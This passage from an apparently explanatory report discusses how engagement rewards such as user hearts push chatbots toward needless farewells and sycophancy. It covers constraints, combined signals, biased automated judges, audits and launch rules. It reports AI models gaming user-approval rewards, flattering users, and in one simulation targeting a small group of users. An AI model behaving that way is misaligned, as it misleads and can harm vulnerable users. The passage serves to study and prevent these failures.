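Roughly 400 completed surveys per group are enough to detect, with 80% probability, an effect as big as the one on social satisfaction, which was about 0.2 standard deviations. Time is a bigger obstacle than survey size. Meta released a new social chatbot about every five weeks, so a three-month result would describe a version that users no longer had. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes a holdback group at Facebook, and a similar group would avoid this problem by covering several releases at once. A laboratory could also study properties that persist across versions, such as warmth or readiness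 to agree, as Kirk and colleagues did with five levels of friendliness. If a property might be harmful, the participants should be informed volunteers under supervision.

### Constraints, multiple rewards and audits

The P[Love] team suggests replacing its weighted mix of rewards with a constraint, so that a reply is rewarded for likely hearts only if it is also helpful. Suppose a complete answer has a helpfulness score of 1.6 and a 2% chance of a heart, a warmer version has 1.55 and 4%, and a cheerful goodbye has 0.4 and 9%. If the developer adds the heart probability with a weight of 30, the goodbye scores highest, with 3.1 to the warmer answer's 2.75. If every reply's helpfulness score must be within 0.1 of the highest, the goodbye is ruled out at any weight, and at a weight of 30 the warmer answer scores 2.75 to the complete one's 2.2. This would probably have prevented many of the farewells.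 In Meta's experiment, each reward model had its own set of prompts, so no helpfulness score directly penalized a needless "bye" on the prompts used for P[Love]. But a constraint can't stop flattery that the helpfulness model also scores highly.

Combining several user signals helps when they bias the policy in different directions. Rewarding hearts encourages a policy to end conversations, while rewarding continued chatting discourages this. Neither reward penalizes telling users what they want to hear, so combining them doesn't either. The GPT-4o update also shows that adding a reward can weaken the effect of one that was preventing a problem.

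Automated judges can have the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges whose instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions suppressed those values. They had searched for values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it.

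Separate audits address validity more directly, because an expert can check whether a claim is true or a booking exists, regardless of whether the user was pleased. The auditors' findings should stay out of the reward, or the policy may learn to satisfy the auditors too. Random sampling is inefficient for finding rare harms. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, the policy learned to target 2% of users, who would account for only about ten of 500 randomly chosen conversations. Auditors should therefore deliberately sample conversations about health, money and relationships, and those with users who seem distressed or dependent.

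A language model can pick out which replies experts should review for sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a grader that matched human judgments of sycophancy on about 92% of examples. If 2% of replies are sycophantic and the grader has equally high error rates on sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies, it would flag about 97 of every 1,000 replies for review, and about 18 of those would be sycophantic.

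The release decision also needs a rule for handling expert doubts. OpenAI's testers noticed that something was wrong, but the company had no rule for weighing their impressions against a successful A/B test. A laboratory could ask experts to compare several hundred replies from the old and new versions without telling them which version each came from. It would decide beforehand how large an increase in false reassurance would stop the launch, regardless of users' ratings.
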